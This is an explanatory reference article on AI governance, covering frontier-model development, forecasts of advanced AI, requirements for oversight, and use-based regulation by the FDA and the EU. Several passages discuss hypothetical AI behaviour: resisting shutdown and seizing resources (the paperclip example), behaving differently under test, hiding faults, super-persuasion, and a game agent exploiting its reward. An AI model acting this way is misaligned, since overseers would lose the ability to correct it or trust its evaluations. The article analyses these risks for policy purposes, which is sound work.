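# AI safety rules and practice today, and what more advanced AI systems would demand of them

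## AI systems now and the more advanced systems people expect

AI governance is the body of laws, company policies, tests and agreements through which governments and companies try to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Most of it is only a few years old and was designed for the systems that existed at the time, but AI companies expect much stronger ones. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and says nobody should deploy such a system without the means to control it. Whether today's rules prepare anyone for systems far more capable than people depends partly on how developers make and use current models, and partly on how soon the stronger ones arrive.

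### How developers make and use a model

A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

Training starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights until it predicts the next word well. The developer can then copy this general model and train it further for particular purposes. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, calls this second step fine-tuning and contrasts it with prompting,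 in which a user describes the task in words and leaves the weights unchanged. Much of the recent progress comes from a further step, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. This method suits coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, much better than it suits choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to show.

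During and after training, developers run *evaluations*, structured tests of what a model can do and tends to do. They then begin *internal use* of the model, often well before any customer sees it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the AI company Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and its staff were already using unreleased models to build the next ones.

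Developers release models in several ways. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model that Anthropic put on sale in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is for general customers, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is mainly for organisations that pass a verification programme. Both stay on computers that Anthropic or its partners run. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model, and no one can recall it afterwards.

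A model by itself only produces output such as text. A developer turns it into an *agent* by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. An agent can edit files, search the web or start another model's training run without a person approving each step. Most worries about near-future AI concern agents.

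### Terms for stronger systems and for the harm they might do

An *advanced system* is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms human experts in nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. *Superintelligence* is the extreme case. Burden cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, however it is built. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. Capability and alignment are separate properties. On Bostrom's view, any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a smarter system will not necessarily be kinder.

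A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large harm short of extinction; statutes define it by the number of deaths or the amount of monetary damage. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Either kind of harm could happen in three ways, which call for different remedies.

*Misuse* occurs when a person wants to cause harm and the system helps, so aligning the system more closely with its user's wishes does not prevent it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. A defender would use such a list to repair the browser, but a criminal would use it to break into computers, which is presumably why OpenAI sells the model only to approved security customers.

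An *accident* is harm that nobody intended. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, describes a small, well-known example. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting points in a computer racing game, expecting it to win, but it went round in circles collecting points instead. The developers could see the fault and fix it.

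*Loss of control* is a situation in which a system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The standard illustration is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. The system has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would then make fewer paperclips, and a reason to take resources, since it could use them to make more. Almost any goal would give it the same two reasons. The argument assumes that the system pursues its goal single-mindedly. Burden points out that humans are intelligent but mostly don't behave like that, and leaves open whether advanced AI systems will.

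### What the strongest systems can do in late 2026

The leading models on sale in late November 2026 include Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family, all released or extended that month. They are best at work that a computer can check, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that frontier models are already superhuman at mathematics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on research work inside the company, agents working unaided succeeded in October at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*,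 by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), uses the term "jagged" for this mix of expert performance on hard tasks and failure on tasks that most people find simple. Models are weak on judgement. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Dependability is also a weakness, and the writer Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents required to succeed four times out of five can manage real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (the OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment).

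### Why the line between "today" and "future" has moved

In July 2025 Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician, and concluded that plenty of time remained. That assessment has aged badly, since sixteen months later agents complete nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Brookings also observed that the newest gains were confined to fields with clear, checkable answers. This has held up fairly well, as models still do worse outside those fields in METR's tests.

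The best-known measure of the change is METR's *time horizon*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines the 50% version as the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. The original METR chart showed the horizon of frontier models doubling about every four months, but the doublings are not all equally hard. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A tenfold rise from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

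AI systems might also speed up the development of their successors, a process now called *recursive self-improvement*. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For decades this was pure speculation. In November 2026 four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the first attempt by outsiders to measure the process with that kind of access to a company's internal data.

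METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many test scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the previous rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers who remain in charge. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as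 fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the conclusion that its progress has accelerated largely on trust. OpenAI published richer data the same month and, on a similar metric, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, whereas Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both could be partly right, since money also buys staff, data and computing power for experiments. It seems that AI now speeds up AI research at the leading companies, but that nobody outside them can tell by how much.

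Even the modest reading makes rules harder to write. Usually, only developers have seen the most capable systems, and those systems already help develop the next generation. A law that takes two years to draft and bring into force will first apply to models that did not exist when drafting began.

### How far the forecasts differ

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end of the range. On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than keep the best human researchers and have no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that systems better than top experts at virtually all tasks,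 which is close to the definition of an advanced system above, will arrive before 2028.

These forecasts change quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for even a lesser milestone, the full automation of programming. As late as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group changed its forecasts mainly because of the METR report. Their own model had assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's figures, and for one of the new forecasts they kept that model and selected the runs that matched. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. But the agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them start from Anthropic's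 internal figures.

Others read the same evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, gave one of the later estimates, saying in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades". A professional association of AI researchers reported in March 2025 that 76% of 475 survey respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The survey question did not ask when general intelligence would arrive, and both views predate the results of 2026.

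Naam makes a more recent case for doubt. He estimates that time horizons projected from test scores are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents complete at 80% success. If horizons doubled every four months, agents would close that gap in about 20 months, so the forecast depends on how fast performance on real work improves. Naam finds that at 80% success, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. Progress was faster at lower success rates. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. Agents are quickly taking on longer tasks but are slow to become reliable at them. People who expect advanced systems soon and people who don't disagree about which trend matters more.

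A range that runs from next year to some decades away is too wide to plan around a date. If the early forecasts are right, the rules that meet the first advanced systems will be more or less the present ones. These are the main instruments:

- Laws on uses set duties for particular applications of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, whichever model is inside the product.
- Laws on models put duties on the developers of the most capable models, whatever the use. A January 2026 guide from METR covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, along with the EU's Code of Practice.
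- Tests look for dangerous abilities or tendencies, ideally before release.
- Company safety frameworks are published policies in which a developer states which capabilities it counts as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.
- Incident reports inform authorities or the public when something has gone wrong.
- In an audit, outsiders check whether a company does what it claims.
- Penalties, mostly fines, make a breach costly after the fact.
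- Agreements between companies or between states commit them to common limits, up to and including a pause in development.

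## What governing a far more capable system would require

Each of these instruments works only under conditions that people rarely spell out, because they usually hold. A fine deters a company only if someone can still collect it after the harm. A test before release protects the public only if the system later behaves much as it did in the test, and an audit is useful only if the auditor can tell good work from bad. Advanced systems could break all of these conditions. Governing such systems would require six things: competent judgement, representative tests, early reach, time to correct, pace and coverage. This reference assesses every instrument discussed later against these six requirements. The grouping is its own, but the arguments for the individual requirements come from political theory, AI safety research and experience with other technologies.

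### Judging a system that outperforms its overseers

*Competent judgement* is overseers' ability to tell whether a system's work and conduct are acceptable. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed this ability. In one of his examples, legislators hand monetary policy to central bank economists who know far more about it than they do. This works because legislators, with help from their own economists, can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. These checks are independent of one another, so leaders who explain their decisions badly must still testify, and the governor can still be removed. With a system far more capable than its overseers, Rost argues, the checks would fail together, because they all depend on the same ability to evaluate performance.

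More information would not necessarily restore that ability. Some American courts use COMPAS, a statistical program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but any trained reviewer who saw it could assess it. Rost calls this problem opacity, and disclosure would solve it. Rost distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, in which overseers have the full record of a system's reasoning and still cannot follow it, so disclosure would not help.

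Overseers could ignore the system's reasoning and judge its results, as most people do with their doctors. Rost accepts this when the gap in ability is moderate, but doubts it would work when the gap is very large, because the system could influence the measures people use to judge it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a related danger, a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any position. An overseer's approval would then prove very little. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, but people would then have to judge the adviser.

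*Representative tests* are tests in which a system's behavior predicts how it will behave in use. A test can be unrepresentative even when the system isn't trying to deceive its testers. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during validation it was partly repeating a doctor's diagnosis.

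More capable systems add two difficulties. A model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Rost (2026) also points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that evaluations can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and look for traces of fissile material without being as clever as the engineers who built the plant, but nobody has found an equivalent way to check what a model can do.

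### Acting before the damage is done

*Early reach* means that rules apply before the danger begins. For a medical device, the danger begins when a doctor uses it on a patient, so approval before sale comes early enough. But developers use AI models internally before they sell them, as Anthropic did in 2026, and a rule that starts with the sale would not cover anything that went wrong before then.

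Luuk (2026) is sceptical of many stories about sudden leaps in AI, but argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that if a system improved itself very quickly, no operator could reduce its intelligence faster than the system raised it. The operator would therefore have to contain the system in advance.

*Time to correct* means that people can see and repair failures before they become irreversible. Much safety regulation grew out of failures that left time for repair. The "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part, did damage, but the market survived. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

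Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would not allow this kind of learning. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but their methods must then work on a system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail at that point, the system can prevent anyone from repairing them, so developers get no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test at length on the ground but cannot retrieve once it has left.

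The central question is whether a fatal failure would come without smaller ones first. If capability grows gradually and badly aligned systems misbehave while they are still weak, developers get many attempts and the space probe is a poor comparison. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected self-improvement, once past a critical point, to reach superintelligence within weeks, which would leave almost no time for warnings. If progress is slower, the argument depends on another premise, such as that a system hides its faults until it can prevail, or that competing developers see the warnings and carry on. Neither is far-fetched. A separate research question is how much lessons from weak systems would help with strong ones.

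Having time to correct mistakes matters so much because it makes up for weaknesses elsewhere. Regulators can approve medical devices on imperfect evidence because they can recall those that turn out badly. If they couldn't recall devices, the tests and the people who interpret them would have to be right the first time.

### Keeping up and leaving nobody out

*Pace* means that rules keep up with systems. Bostrom and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence is coming this century, and ask how this would change people's policy priorities, whatever their starting point. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from many starting points rather than a single ideal policy.

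One such change is to give more weight to speed. International norms and institutions usually take years or decades to build, so Bostrom and colleagues want the world to be able to adopt global arrangements much faster than states can negotiate and ratify a treaty. They also see a danger that governments will rush through bad rules. One way to reconcile speed with care is the US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plans, which set out in advance the permitted changes to an AI medical device and the conditions that trigger a new review. The manufacturer can then improve the device without a new application each time. The method depends on foreseeing how the product will change, which is much harder for a model that can do many different things.

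*Coverage* means that no developer or state outside the rules can create the same danger. Developers racing to build superintelligence have reason to cut safety research, refuse delays and avoid control methods that make a system slower or more expensive. A careful developer could lose that race to a careless one, and everyone would share the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence but shares the risk. Coverage can also fail when a state leaves an agreement. Any party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003.

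Complete coverage would have its own drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues want some actor to be able to stabilise the world if a failure of coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe. The means they mention include intensive global surveillance and a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Several of their other aims are hard to reconcile with this. They want to avoid needless concentration of wealth and power, to give everyone exposed to the risk a share of the benefits, and to prevent the mistreatment of any digital minds that can suffer. They also want progress to be fast enough for people alive now to enjoy it, so even a precautionary delay has a downside. Weighing these aims requires people who understand the technology and can abandon a plan that turns out to be mistaken.

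### How present arrangements score

Rost has tried to rate arrangements against explicit standards. His six standards concern legitimate authority, so they overlap with the six requirements without matching them:

- Legitimacy: people can understand and accept the reasons for decisions that bind them.
- Accountability: an independent body can observe conduct, demand explanations and impose consequences.
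- Corrigibility: people can correct, constrain or shut down the system.
- Non-domination: people can effectively contest the power that others hold over them.
- Subsidiarity: decisions stay at the lowest level that can make them well.
- Resilience: the failure of one part does not bring down the whole.

In his first paper, Rost applies these standards to an imaginary superintelligent system that holds a limited public office, such as checking compliance with a treaty. A constitution lets people suspend or dissolve the office, and the system at least tries to do its job. Rost still finds structural failures on four of the standards. Better institutions might repair the failures on subsidiarity and resilience, for example by having several systems check one another. He thinks the failures on legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory. Accountability and corrigibility depend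 more on technical progress.

An obvious objection is that Rost's premises guarantee his result. He takes standards that require people to understand their governors and applies them to a governor he has defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results under these standards, so the standards don't fail everything. This answers only part of the objection, because his definition still largely determines the result on legitimacy. He concedes that if better tools could make a superintelligence's reasoning intelligible, its failure on legitimacy would become a solvable technical problem. Rost also discloses that he directs an organisation that studies this kind of governance.

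The second paper is about people governing AI systems rather than an AI system governing. Rost rates six arrangements and orders them by how much more capable the AI is than its overseers, except for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and appears only as an analogy.

| Arrangement | Strong on | Adequate on | Strained on | Failing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
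| Sentencing software in US courts | – | Corrigibility, subsidiarity, resilience | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | – |
| FDA rules for AI medical devices | Accountability, corrigibility | Legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity | Resilience | – |
| EU AI Act | – | Corrigibility, subsidiarity, resilience | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination | – |
| IAEA inspections | Accountability, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, resilience | Corrigibility, non-domination | – |
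| UK AI Security Institute | – | Accountability, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, non-domination, resilience | Corrigibility |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | – | – | Corrigibility, subsidiarity | Legitimacy, accountability, non-domination, resilience |

Rost concludes from this that legitimacy and non-domination show strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience, perhaps because they require people to understand what the system is doing. A regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system. Rost also finds that the kind of opacity changes down the table. Ordinary legal reform could end the secrecy of sentencing software by requiring disclosure, but disclosure helps little when a model behaves differently under test, or when a company writes the standard, runs the test and interprets the result itself.

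Rost acknowledges that the evidence for a general trend is thin. He did all the rating alone. The arrangements that deal with the most capable systems are also the newest and legally the weakest, so this sample cannot separate the effects of capability from those of weak institutions. The UK institute, a government body that tests frontier models, fails on corrigibility because it has no power to block a release, and it would lack that power even if the models were simple. Without the voluntary commitments (and again leaving out the IAEA), the number of strained or failing ratings from sentencing software to the UK institute is 3, 1, 3 and 4, which shows no clear trend. The table also rates the voluntary commitments in isolation, although the EU AI Act covers some of the same companies' models. Two of Rost's observations do not depend on the ratings: models can behave differently when tested,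 and AI has no counterpart to counting centrifuges. He considers these the findings most likely to survive replication.

The FDA, which oversees more than 1,250 authorised AI devices, scores best, an encouraging sign that legal powers and experience matter a lot. But most of those devices do one narrow job that its reviewers can still assess, and the FDA had authorised no generative AI device by the time Rost wrote.

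### The case that AI is a normal technology

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that, like electricity or the internet, it is transformative but slow to spread and open to human control. They reject the idea of a superintelligence that people must contain. They expect the largest economic and social effects of AI to take decades.

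Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world, and argue that power is what matters for safety. People owe their power more to tools than to raw brainpower. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. AI is another such tool, so the relevant comparison is between an AI system alone and people working with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI alone to win by a wide margin in only a few tasks, such as chess, where speed of calculation decides the outcome. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They suggest that experiments in which a model persuades people to give to charity would not settle the question of persuasion, because people often give anyway.

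Even a very capable model has little effect until companies build products around it and people change how they work, which happens slowly. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of learning on real roads. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but the distinction between availability and use still holds.

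Narayanan and Kapoor treat control as ordinary engineering. They favour methods that fall between aligning a model perfectly and having a person approve its every action. An operator can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it for unusual behaviour, make its actions reversible and stop it automatically when it crosses a limit. A simpler, more reliable AI system can supervise a more capable one. In their view, commercial pressure often helps, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Where it doesn't, regulators can step in, as they did to end races to the bottom in meatpacking, steamboats and aviation.

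Narayanan and Kapoor also think that measures aimed at superintelligence could do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes this point about nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint and fails when someone gets past it, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

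Luuk reaches a similar conclusion with a more formal argument. He expresses what an agent can accomplish as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, or the actions available to the agent. Intelligence achieves nothing without knowledge and control, but control alone can do great harm, as rulers of ordinary ability have shown. Archimedes was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked the observations and mathematics of the next two thousand years. A superintelligence would likewise have to wait for experiments before it could develop a new physical technology.

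To estimate how much intelligence would speed up such a search, Luuk models an agent choosing which hypothesis to test next. A fraction r of the hypotheses are productive. The agent picks the best one with probability β, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of a productive choice is β + (1 − β)r. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 chooses a productive one 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds nine times (0.9/0.1). In the simulations it ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. When Luuk required extra authorisation at ten points in a digital setting, the advantage fell from 8.6 to 2.8 times, because the more intelligent agent had wasted little time to begin with and the delays lengthened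 its search proportionally more.

The numbers are less informative than they look. The ceiling of nine depends on the two values of β that Luuk picked, and nobody knows the right value for a person or a superintelligence. He also assumes that a test takes equally long whoever designs it, although a cleverer agent might devise more revealing tests. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration and notes that it leaves out races between developers. The qualitative point is more convincing, because some experiments take months however clever the experimenter is, and an agent without access to a power grid cannot switch the grid off.

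Luuk makes an exception for purely digital activity, where a system can run trials at computer speed. If every complex computer system contains a flaw that gives access to critical controls, and a superintelligence would quickly find it, restricting access is futile and alignment is the only safeguard left. Luuk thinks this depends on how people build each system. GPT-6 Cyber found flaws in Firefox, which is mature and widely used software, but this does not show that a model could use such flaws to take control of something vital before defenders responded.

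The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises, including that AI will diffuse slowly and that control is sufficient without alignment. Part of the disagreement is about which settings to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because of hospitals, factories and roads, where mistakes can do serious harm and habits are hard to change. AI companies can use a new model in their own research much sooner, so change could be fast inside the companies even if the wider economy adopts AI slowly. METR saw the acceleration at Anthropic in this kind of internal research.

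### What survives if the dissenters are right

Governing AI requires competent judgement and representative tests, whichever view of its future is right. Auditing and monitoring need people who recognise a bad result, and the sepsis tool, though far from superintelligent, failed because its test did not resemble its use. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, both requirements become much easier to meet, since people equipped with AI tools could keep up with the systems they oversee.

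The case for rules that apply before release still holds, but more narrowly. Narayanan and Kapoor locate the risk mainly in deployment, so for most products, rules at the point of use would come soon enough. But as far as safety is concerned, a developer that gives agents access to its own computers has deployed them, even if it never sells the model. Luuk's argument for containment in advance also applies to this internal use.

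The dissenting arguments ease the requirement for time to correct mistakes more than any other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption would provide this time. Luuk argues that physical experiments would provide it for new weapons or materials but not for attacks on computer systems, so people would have to build delays and second approvals into the most important digital actions. Companies have a commercial reason to remove such delays. If there were time to correct mistakes, the argument that people get only one chance would lose most of its force, except where one system controls so much that its failure would itself be a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that possibility and treat it as a reason to prevent concentrations of power.

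If AI took decades to spread, keeping pace with it would be an ordinary problem of government. Legislators could manage it, though not effortlessly, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain of sclerosis in the US federal government.

The focus of coverage would shift from AI developers to the institutions a hostile system might attack. If defences at banks, hospitals and power stations can withstand such a system, it matters less that every developer in the world follows the same rules. But Luuk also wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, and that still depends on every developer, because a single one could undo everyone else's restraint by publishing a model that contains it. Military AI is a larger gap. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude it from their analysis, so their reassurance about races does not extend to competition between armed states.

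## How laws decide what to regulate: by use or by model

Laws on uses of AI are older than laws on models. They cover most of the harm AI causes now, because most of it happens in hospitals, hiring offices, banks and other places that already had rules.

### AI medical devices in the United States

The FDA's rules for medical devices, which Rost rated highest, begin with the purpose a manufacturer states for its product. *Generative AI and health misinformation* explains that software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The definition therefore covers a program that looks for tumours on a scan but not one that books the scan.

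The manufacturer must then get the FDA's permission to sell the device. Rost lists three routes. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires the most evidence. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The 510(k) route is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, which does not require prospective tests on people.

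Once hospitals use the device, its manufacturer must report malfunctions and injuries to an FDA database called MAUDE, and doctors may report them too. A serious fault leads to a recall, which can mean repairing the device or withdrawing it.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 43 had been recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Lee and colleagues matched a slightly later list of 950 devices against the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

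So review before sale lets a fair number of faulty products through, and the later steps catch at least some of them. The number they miss is harder to estimate. Of the 43 recalled devices in the study by Ren and colleagues, 22 appeared neither in MAUDE nor in the safety notices of 18 European countries. Either manufacturers found those faults some other way, or the search by product name missed some reports. A faulty device can stay in use for a year or more, but the harm is limited because each device does one job and hospitals can usually go back to working without it.

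The most common problem among the recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected. The whole procedure relies on the stated purpose, but users depart from it even with narrow products.

### The EU's banned and high-risk uses

The EU AI Act applies the same idea across many fields. It bans some uses outright, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk. For high-risk uses, companies must meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. One group of high-risk systems is standalone AI used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The other group is AI inside products that EU safety rules already covered, such as medical devices and machinery.

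Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed them and added two bans. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* gives the new dates.

| Rule | Original date | Date since the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
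| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay came about because the Act states its requirements in general terms, and the EU's standardisation committee needed more time to write the technical standards that turn them into instructions. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows the published standards will be legally presumed to comply. For AI in hiring, the wait is sixteen months longer than planned, even though regulators understand this type of product fairly well.

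Delays matter less where another law already covers the harm. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over its Grok chatbot, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. The Commission did not have to wait for the new ban because it could use the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

### When a product has no fixed purpose

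Regulation by use suits a product with a fixed purpose because a reviewer can work out nearly everything else from that purpose. If a device looks for strokes on brain scans, the reviewer knows what the inputs are, what a right answer is, which patients to test it on and what harm a mistake could do. The manufacturer is also clearly responsible, since it chose the purpose.

A general-purpose assistant has no such purpose. Companies that sell one typically disclaim medical advice in their terms of service, which keeps the product outside the FDA's device rules, but consumers use it for diagnosis and treatment anyway. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* calls this a paradox, because the same uses would normally require rigorous review. EU law is similar. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a tool like ChatGPT does not become a medical device merely because it can answer medical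 questions or somebody uses it that way.

Agents make it harder to regulate AI by use. If a shopkeeper asks an agent to run her business for a week, it might rank job applicants, check customers' credit and advise an employee about a back injury, although nobody decided to deploy a hiring tool, a credit tool or a medical device. The AI Act partly addresses this, since a business that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's legal duties. But a shopkeeper who did not know that the agent would rank applicants would struggle to test how well it does so.

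Generative devices are also harder to test. They may accept open-ended inputs, perform several subtasks and give different answers to similar questions, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* describes generalist systems that take on tasks outside their training. EU device law requires manufacturers to define and estimate their products' risks, but nobody can list every risk of a product that will attempt almost any task. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of language models conflict with this approach.

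In August 2026, after two advisory meetings on the subject, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. It would rank them by how much they do on their own, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the more novel idea of assessing these products somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. A manufacturer would first run benchmark tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. It might then try the product in "shadow deployment", alongside clinicians but without affecting care, and repeat the tests periodically after release.

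The comparison with doctors addresses generality, because medical boards don't list every case a doctor may see. But boards know from long experience how people who pass medical exams go on to practise, and nobody has comparable experience with AI models. Because models' abilities are uneven, a good exam result is a weaker guide to how they will perform in use. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that it has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

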